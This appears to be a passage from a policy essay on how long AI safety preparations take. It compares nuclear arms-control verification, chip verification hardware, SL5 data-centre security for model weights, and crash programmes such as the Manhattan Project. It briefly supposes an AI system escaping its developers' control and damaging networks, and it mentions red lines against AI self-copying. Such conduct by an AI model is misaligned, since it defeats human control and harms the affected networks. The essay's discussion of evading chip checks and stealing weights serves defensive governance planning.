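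The two sides relied on detailed rules, which ran to 105 pages, rather than on goodwill. Signs near the Soviet cables in Nevada warned of deadly force, and Americans needed an invitation to enter the Soviet trailer camp. When Soviet inspectors searched American luggage, they found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the test site. The State Department said the three Americans responsible wouldn't return, and the work continued. The incident could have ended a less carefully designed project, but the rules had allowed for it.

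Participants later said the personal contact mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The center also calls the experiment a product of the thaw that began with Gorbachev, so trust between the leaders came first and made the scientists' work possible. The scientists then gave negotiators enough confidence in the measurements to write new rules, which they finished in June 1990. The Senate then approved the treaty easily.

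Even with two willing leaders, the treaty took effect four years and five months after the scientists first met. If American and Chinese scientists began similar work on AI in January 2027 and kept to that pace, a treaty would take effect in mid-2031, which is too late if the fastest forecasts are right. The experiment took only nine months from the leaders' decision to the second explosion. A government that wants to save time could therefore support joint experiments before deciding whether it wants a treaty.

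### Whether verification can replace trust

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that an arms agreement can work without much trust. Few people in Washington trusted the Soviet Union in 1987, but the treaty let American teams visit 130 Soviet missile sites and keep up to thirty inspectors permanently at the gates of a former missile factory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections in the first sixty days and Soviet teams carried out 31. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

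The United States built its inspection agency in less than six months. Reagan ordered it on 15 January 1988, and the first forty or so officers arrived in early February. They held practice inspections in the spring and the first real one on 1 July. This was possible because the armed forces already had missile officers, Russian linguists and former attachés who knew the Soviet Union, and some recruits had helped to negotiate the treaty. A state that wants AI inspectors in six months will likewise need people who already understand data centres and speak the other side's language.

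But a state has to let the inspectors in, and even one that intends to comply may have reasons to refuse. Khrushchev feared that inspectors were spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A government that has fallen behind in AI could fear inspection for the same reason, and one that is ahead would worry about losing its secrets.

The two sides also have to agree on how much inspection is enough. In the early 1960s the United States wanted twenty inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, so there were presumably about a hundred a year. If ten of the hundred were secret tests and inspectors chose tremors at random, three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one, five would have a 42% chance, and twenty would have a 90% chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing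 the most suspicious tremors.

Kennedy was prepared to consider five or six inspections, and Khrushchev had suggested he might accept two or three. They were close to a compromise when Khrushchev withdrew his offer, so his main objection was probably to having foreign inspectors at all. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any realistic number of inspections would catch underground tests. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought they were asking the wrong question, because a treaty with some risk of cheating could still be safer than no treaty. How much verification a state needs depends on what a rival could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. A few hidden nuclear tests would hardly have changed the balance of power. If a single secret training run could produce a decisive advantage in AI, states would need a much higher chance of catching it.

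Finally, the parties have to believe the results and be willing to act on them. The right to carry out INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the commission meant to settle such disputes failed to do so. The United States withdrew in August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Satellite monitoring continued, but it couldn't make the two governments agree on what had happened. So verification greatly reduces the trust an agreement needs, but the parties still need some trust to set up verification and keep it working.

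### When crises speed up diplomacy

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", and it was working by 30 August, ten months after the crisis. The nuclear test ban treaty took only slightly longer. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept some inspections, and although he later changed his mind, the treaty was in force by October 1963.

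Both ideas predated the crisis. American disarmament proposals from April 1962 had already included better communication links, and diplomats had been working on a test ban for years. The crisis frightened both leaders, and afterward they wanted a visible success.

Another crisis had the opposite effect. By the spring of 1960 the test ban negotiators had settled most of a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests. They left the leaders to decide, at a summit in Paris that May, how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend the small tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The summit collapsed, and the negotiators reached no agreement before Eisenhower left office. The treaty of 1963 was weaker than the one within reach in 1960, because it let states test bombs of any size underground.

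The Cuban missile crisis showed both governments a danger they shared, while the U-2 flight confirmed the Soviet belief that Americans wanted to inspect in order to spy. An AI crisis could likewise help or hinder an agreement. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged networks in both countries, the damage might push them towards an agreement, but if one country caught the other stealing its most advanced model, talks would probably stop.

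War can also speed up diplomacy, but negotiations may still take years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the quicker pace of the chemical weapons talks in the late 1980s to the use of these weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. That war ended in 1988, and the negotiators needed four more years to reach an agreement. Planners can't count on a crisis coming at a useful time or being survivable, but governments could make much better use of one if they already had a draft agreement and a tested way to verify it.

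### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety only after a change of president in Washington, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that such talks were in their country's interest because they could reveal China's progress and weaknesses. That benefit may persuade Washington to take part, but it could also discourage Beijing, since Khrushchev kept inspectors out to deny the United States the same sort of information.

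The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during a state visit by Xi, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. On 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

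These are promises to talk and to warn each other, and they don't limit what either country may build. The channel could work soonest. The 1963 hotline took ten weeks from signature to service, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers set up to exchange notices about missiles, took six and a half months. An AI channel may need more preparation than either, because officials first have to decide what counts as an incident and who can explain one.

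Unofficial talks have gone on for longer than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Since October 2023, leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met several times to discuss the most serious risks from AI. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event were still discussing practical ways to make the official dialogue work (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

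The two countries have taken some of the steps the nuclear powers took. They have begun to describe a common danger, and some of their experts know each other. But they have no agreed way to verify a limit on AI and haven't started to negotiate one. They could move faster by limiting something each can already observe from outside, as the negotiators of 1963 did, and accepting that the agreement will leave a lot out. They may also have to agree before either side is sure of winning the race, because a side that was sure would have less reason to sign.

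### Rules for autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on a use of AI concern weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, decided in November 2013 to discuss them. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some states objected to the word "negotiate", so the decision uses the word "elaborating". The decision doesn't specify that the instrument will be legally binding.

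The delay came even though 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and the United States and Russia, which have the technology, don't want to be bound. Campaigners called the outcome "watered-down" and pointed out that armies are already using AI to select targets.

The talks also involve little continuous work. The chair of the committee preparing the decision proposed fifteen days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, while a group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a finished draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The chair's total of thirty days is about as long as the five weeks two delegations took to write the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Governments need time between sessions to consult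 their armed forces and allies, but they could meet far more often if they wanted a result sooner.

Willing states could also agree to a treaty without the unwilling ones. In October 1996, after the same convention had produced only weak limits on landmines, Canada invited other governments to write a complete ban, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same and hope that it gradually changes what armies regard as acceptable. Limits on the most powerful AI systems would need far fewer signatures than the landmine ban, but they won't work without the United States and China, which build nearly all of those systems.

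## Verification equipment and secure data centres

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most powerful AI systems, each would need a way to catch the other cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, each could detect the other's tests from a distance, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Some plans for governing AI therefore depend on special hardware, which takes years to design, make and install.

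If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^27 operations, inspectors could sometimes rule out a violation by counting chips. A site with 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second can do at most 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, so inspectors who trust the chip count would know that the site couldn't break the limit in that time. At a site ten times larger, they would also need to know what the chips compute, since the owner might only be running models for customers rather than training one. Neither check works on chips that the owner has secretly moved elsewhere. Limits on who may build a dangerous model also achieve little if thieves can copy its weights, the files that make up a trained model.

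The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count operations and prove that the chip had stayed within a limit, without revealing the model or the data. That would suit rivals who fear that inspectors will steal their secrets.

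The modules' rules would be adjustable, so engineers could start on the hardware before diplomats had agreed on the limits. But in 2025 the modules were still only a concept. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building their components into new chips, fitting them to existing chips, or changing only the firmware or software. The lead time depends largely on which option is chosen.

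### From a specification to working chips

To add a feature to a chip, engineers specify what it must do, design the circuits and check them in simulation. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Changing a circuit after that means going through the factory again. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that buyers have to approach chipmakers while the architecture can still change, because hardware security features take years to develop.

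Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced its Rubin generation in June 2024 and had only recently started shipping it in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than two years, and the designers presumably started before the announcement. Google, in a hurry, designed, built and deployed its first AI chip in 15 months, but that chip was far simpler and could only run models, not train them.

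Manufacturing adds about half a year. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put fabrication at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, followed by about six weeks of packaging and testing. A chip meant to enforce a treaty needs harsher testing than this, because a state that wanted to cheat would assign its best engineers to breaking the chip's seal. If they succeeded after a million chips were in use, a software update could not repair the seal. Paying experts to attack prototypes before tape-out would take time, but much less than replacing the chips.

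Customers then have to buy the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 Hopper-generation chips in the third quarter of 2022 and more than 420,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Summed, these estimates put Hopper chips' share of the computing power sold since the start of 2022 at 44% after a year on the market and 66% after eighteen months. Their share of all computing power was lower, because the figures omit older chips and some manufacturers.

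A feature can also spread more slowly than the chips that carry it. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which let chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, took three to four years to come into wide use. Developers probably needed some of that time to adapt their software. They had a commercial reason to adopt the formats, but a verification feature offers the chip's owner no such benefit.

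If companies agree on a specification in January 2027, roughly two-thirds of the world's computing power would have the feature by the start of 2031, after two years of design, six months of manufacturing and eighteen months of sales. A crash programme could shorten the design stage, but the total would be hard to cut much below three years.

### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

The last of those stages depends on how fast the world adds chips. If installed computing power grows *g*-fold a year, the amount that existed *τ* years ago is *g*^(−*τ*) of today's total. Equipment from the last *τ* years therefore makes up

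1 − *g*^(−*τ*)

of the total, if nobody has retired any old chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A more recent measurement, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* in November 2026, puts growth in capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. The table uses both rates and adds a much slower one.

| Years since every new chip got the feature | Share at *g* = 1.5 | Share at *g* = 2.6 | Share at *g* = 3 |
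|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 33% | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 96% |

These are best cases because they assume that every chip sold from the first day has the feature. The Hopper generation fell short of that because customers kept buying older models and other companies' chips. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured from 2022, the formula would have given 83% after eighteen months instead of 66%.

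These long lead times matter for treaties because an agreement that stopped countries from adding computing power would also stop them from replacing unguarded chips with guarded ones. Governments that want both the limit and guarded chips would have to let companies swap old chips for new ones, or have the guarded chips installed before the limit takes effect.

Old chips also remain usable, although at 2.6-fold annual growth they make up only 15% of the total after two years. If every new chip had a guarantee from January 2027, the chips without one would include all those on which developers trained the models of 2026, and better algorithms would get more out of them each year. A government wouldn't need many of them to cheat. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or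 two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026.

A treaty therefore has to deal with older chips directly, by registering them and either monitoring or destroying them. If the feature arrives a year late, there will be about 2.6 times as much unguarded computing power to find.

### Checking chips that already exist

Regulators can get some information about a chip's location much sooner by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look nearer unless someone extracts the signing key and uses it in another device.

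In practice, network equipment also adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring buildings.

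Location checks don't need a new chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version seemed feasible and fairly cheap, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. The law has taken longer than the technology. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave exporters 180 days to add location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

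That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could do what the bill asked. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If the act becomes law this month, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. That would be 31 months after Cotton introduced a bill on the subject, when the technology largely existed already.

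Nvidia has begun to act without a legal requirement. On 30 November, in the week its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, it announced wider export-control programmes (Dille, in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026)). They include location verification for foreign companies that rent out its chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's tracking software covers 100,000 chips, but that the company gave no date for the new requirement.

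The act would also leave out most of the computing power a treaty has to cover. It applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. China would be unlikely to accept a system that monitored only chips outside the United States.

Location is also only part of what treaty inspectors would want to know. The quicker methods each leave something out.

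| Method | Likely time until it works | What it can show | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Months | What a chip reports about its own work | The owner may falsify the report |
| Network-delay check | About a year | Roughly where a chip is | Says nothing about what it computes |
| Human inspectors | Six months to a year | Which chips are at a site | Sees nothing between visits |
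| Sealed box around existing chips | Unknown, since the design is unproven | Potentially what a chip computes | Crews must handle every chip, and may miss hidden ones |
| Feature inside new chips | Three to four years for most computing power | Potentially what a chip computes, all the time | Leaves old chips unguarded |

Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers judged methods for locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and delay checks passed. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, since somebody has to visit the site when a chip stops responding. As Rehman points out, these visits have to come at random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date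 can move the evidence.

CSET compared these methods as defences against smugglers. A smuggler wants working chips at a reasonable price and may give up if evasion costs too much. A government that breaks a treaty controls the building, the computers around each chip and the network, and can spend whatever it takes. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory and code protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips don't try to defend against physical attack. Software on such chips can catch many smugglers, but it is a weak basis for trust between rival states.

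A sealed box fitted to existing chips might fill part of that gap. Unlike chip design, the fitting can be done in parallel, so extra crews could make it much faster, provided the box had already been designed and tested.

### Five levels of security for model weights

Protecting weights from theft raises similar problems, although here the owner wants the protection to work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professional hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states. Level 5, known as SL5, should plausibly stop those states even when the theft is a top priority. Thiergart and colleagues picture such an attack as 1,000 experts working for years with up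 to $1 billion.

RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security might require investments "starting today", well beyond what companies were on course to make. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which builds on RAND's work, IFP asks the White House to coordinate a national effort over two to three years. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the requirements with long lead times, which they say companies can't add at short notice.

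The goal is for companies to have the buildings and hardware ready so that they can switch to SL5, the highest level, within six months of deciding to, rather than operate at it from the start. Waiting makes sense because SL5 would slow research. Computers that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively there, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

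### What has to be part of the building

Shielding is the hardest part to add late. Computers leak faint radio signals that a spy can use to reconstruct what they are processing, so the standard requires shielding around every room with access to protected information. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, with almost no windows and protection wherever pipes, cables or air ducts pass through. Builders also have to install separate power conditioning, because power lines can leak information too. A company adding all this to a working data centre would probably have to remove the computers first.

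Chip protections also have to be designed in from the start. Each accelerator (AI chip) needs a secret identity from the factory, its own control over who can read its memory, and encrypted links to neighbouring chips. A company that hasn't asked for these before tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing, has to wait for the next design.

Other measures can come later. A company can put double-door entrances at the edge of an existing secure area, require two people to approve any operation on the weights, and install encryption devices from two different suppliers on its lines between sites. It can also order shielded cabinets for the computers that handle weights. The standard requires these cabinets to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. It requires the cabinets in addition to a shielded room, but they could give some protection in a building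 without one.

A cap on outgoing data is among the more useful additions because model weights are far larger than the text a model produces. Leaking two terabytes of weights through a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about six months, but the same connection can carry 125,000 characters of text a second. A hardware limiter slows the theft even if nobody notices it. The cap would hinder a company running many thousands of AI researchers at once, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only results and keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside.

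Vetting staff takes longer than installing such devices. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with interviews and close monitoring for the highest. It expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against a determined state, and suggests that government help or new legal powers may be necessary. It also leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned.

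Even a perfectly secure data centre wouldn't protect the ideas behind a model, because an employee can give away an important technique in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting these ideas, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Christiano's condition for ending a pause is that companies can protect both their models and their research secrets, so it is harder to meet than SL5 for weights alone.

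If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, equipment that developers install in 2027 and 2028 will make up about 85% of the total by the end of 2028. They can therefore protect most computing power by designing security into new sites instead of rebuilding old ones, but they are already choosing the walls and chips for many of the new sites.

Thiergart and colleagues intend the secure data centre mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research completely. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a year or two before the task force's target date. If that forecast is right, the first company to build one will have to keep it in a data centre that the most capable spies can probably get into, or delay training it until a more secure data centre is ready.

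## What crash programmes achieved, and what they drew on

People who want a safeguard sooner than usual often call for a new Manhattan Project. In *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) observed that such calls came almost every week, for causes from cancer to nutritional supplements. The wartime project built an atomic bomb in under three years, and in 2020 Operation Warp Speed helped deliver Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Both programmes began after other people had spent years on the slowest part of the work.

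### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. A bomb needs a material in which the reaction runs extremely fast. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor.

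The American government was slow to act. President Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, and the government provided the first funding, $6,000, the following February (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). A British report changed minds in July 1941 by estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for an existing aircraft to carry, and that one could be ready in about two years.

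By May 1942 the scientists in charge had three ways of separating uranium-235 and one of making plutonium. They couldn't tell which would work best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. On 1 December, the day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

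This haste caused repeated shutdowns and repairs. In July 1944 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos also had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb, because plutonium from the reactors would have set it off too early. A small group there had been studying another design since 1943, and the laboratory tested it successfully on 16 July 1945.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) gives an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, which had risen to $400 million by December 1942. Wellerstein notes that about 80% of the money went on the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos. Most of the 125,000 people working on the project in June 1944 were therefore doing work that the government could speed up by hiring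 more people.

Groves made a difference too. The first officer in charge had put off buying a site in Tennessee until he could study it further, and Groves acted to obtain it within two days of his appointment. But his leading physicists already had years of relevant experience. Ernest Lawrence, who led the work on one of the separation methods, had been building particle accelerators since 1930, and Enrico Fermi, who built the Chicago reactor, had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934.

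### Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. Regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the usual time for a new vaccine at five to ten years.

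The health and defence departments ran the operation together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the choice of vaccines, and General Gustave Perna ran production and delivery. They backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that the programme could continue if one technology failed. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion during 2020, while the pandemic was costing the world economy hundreds of billions of dollars a month. Two of the six vaccines never won American authorisation.

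Factories made doses while the trials were still running, but money could do less to speed up the trials. Volunteers needed two injections three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second. Researchers also had to wait for enough people to fall ill, so the trials finished quickly partly because the epidemic was so bad. If 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, there are 75 cases a month, and a trial that needs 150 takes two months. If the disease were ten times rarer, the same trial would take twenty months.

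Warp Speed's share of the credit is also disputable. Vaccine development had been under way for four months when the programme began, and Pfizer took no American money to develop its vaccine, although it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion. The programme probably did more to increase the number of doses than to bring forward the first one, but it still missed its original target of 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, the two authorised suppliers had released about 64 million.

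### Lead times counted from the earlier work

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions from which a cell makes a protein. In 1990 American researchers showed that mice make proteins from mRNA injected into their muscles. But mRNA was hard to use as a medicine because the immune system reacted strongly to it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that altering one of mRNA's building blocks avoided much of this reaction. Other researchers spent years developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells.

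Vaccine designers also had to know which protein to use. Work on SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, had pointed to the "spike" on the surface of coronaviruses, but the spike changes shape when it comes into contact with a cell. By 2017 researchers studying MERS, another related disease, had shown that two small changes hold the spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna's designers could make the same changes within days of seeing the new sequence.

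| Programme | Counting from | Time to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, tested July 1945 | Army sets up the Manhattan District, August 1942 | 2 years 11 months |
| | Roosevelt's committee, October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| | Leo Szilárd's idea of a chain reaction, September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| Covid-19 vaccine, authorised December 2020 | Warp Speed announced, May 2020 | 7 months |
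| | Virus sequence published, January 2020 | 11 months |
| | Stabilised MERS spike, 2017 | More than 3 years |
| | Altered mRNA, 2005 | 15 years |
| | First mRNA injected into mice, 1990 | More than 30 years |

The essay *Are you really in a race?* dates Szilárd's idea to 1933. No government was trying to build a bomb that year, and he kept the idea secret for years, so the longest figures overstate how long the work had to take. Much of the delay in mRNA research was also avoidable, since Karikó struggled for years to win grants. Still, the vaccine's eleven months covered only the final stage, after fifteen years of earlier work. A planner who cites the vaccine as a precedent has to check whether the equivalent earlier work is complete.

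### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer through the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years.

Nobody yet knew what makes a cell cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity. The institute spent heavily on looking for viruses behind the common human cancers, most of which turned out not to be caused by viruses. In 1976 researchers found that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the bird's own cells, which suggested that damage to a cell's own genes could cause cancer. The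 first drug designed to block the product of a known cancer mutation reached American patients in 2001. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third.

Wellerstein thinks it is perhaps unfair to call the programme a failure, since many cancers are now treatable and researchers learned a great deal. Even the search for viruses helped to reveal how cancer genes work. But Nixon's supporters had wanted a cure in five years, and researchers couldn't learn enough in that time to find one, even with triple the budget.

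### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had a clear goal and good science behind it. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that it had worked in a trial involving 1.8 million children, and the American government licensed it the same day. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the virus with formaldehyde, but two pools of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, about 120,000 doses, still contained live virus. This vaccine gave some 40,000 children a mild form of polio, paralysed 51 and killed five. The children infected other people, 113 of whom were paralysed and five of whom died.

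During the trial, manufacturers had to make eleven batches in a row without live virus. The government dropped that rule when it licensed the vaccine, so a company could discard a batch containing live virus without reporting it. Cutter had discarded about a third of its batches for this reason, which was a clear sign that its process was unreliable.

Testing the finished vaccine was a weak substitute. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus, a batch of 60,000 contains about 60 dangerous doses, but a test of 100 doses has a 90% chance of finding none. An AI developer with a deadline faces the same problem, because a model that does something dangerous once in a thousand conversations will usually pass a test of a hundred.

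Warp Speed's managers took financial risks by paying for doses they might have had to throw away, but they kept the large trials. A crash programme for AI safety also needs to risk money rather than skimp on testing, since its results are worth little if haste makes them unreliable.

### What the successes had in common

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had atomic bomb projects during the Second World War, but Gosling notes that only the American one succeeded before the war ended. The Germans had discovered fission, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy. Vaccine programmes have failed too. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but four decades later none was on the market.

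Stine calculates that the American government spent $118 billion on new energy technology between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 prices. This is nearly as much as it spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings combined, but people have generally judged the results less successful. Stine attributes the difference to the earlier programmes each having one concrete goal and a government that would use the product itself. The energy programmes had several goals, some of them conflicting, and their inventions had to make money for private companies.

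Both successes had a goal that everyone could recognise, a fairly quick way to tell whether they had reached it, and science that was nearly ready. Their sponsors tolerated waste, and one authority could settle disputes. The cancer and AIDS efforts lacked the science, and the energy programmes had no single goal. With so few cases, these conditions are only a rough guide, and meeting most of them doesn't guarantee success.

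A single authority also has a drawback. Wellerstein writes that secrecy kept Congress out and left wartime policy on the bomb to fewer than a dozen people. The project began as protection against a German bomb and ended with the use of two bombs on Japan, and hardly anyone involved had a chance to question the change.

The table compares the main preparations for advanced AI with these conditions. It leaves out tolerance of waste, which depends on whoever is paying.

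| Preparation | Clear goal | Quick test | Enough existing knowledge | One authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known, measurable failures in models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a company |
| Basic theory of alignment | Disputed | No | No | Possible, but might narrow the search |
| Training research leaders | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Staffing a testing institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
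| Standards for AI safety | Partly | Rarely | Often not | Yes, within one jurisdiction |
| Agreement between rival states | Partly | No, since cheating may stay hidden | Partly | No |
| Secure data centres | Yes | Partly, by hiring attackers | Mostly | Yes |

Secure data centres are a good candidate for a crash programme. The draft SL5 standard describes much of what to build, governments have decades of experience with shielded rooms, and construction is a large part of the cost, as it was in the Manhattan Project. An agreement between rival states is a poor candidate because nobody can give orders to both sides, though parts of it, such as designing measuring equipment, could go faster. Alignment is harder to place because it spans the top two rows.

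### A crash programme for alignment

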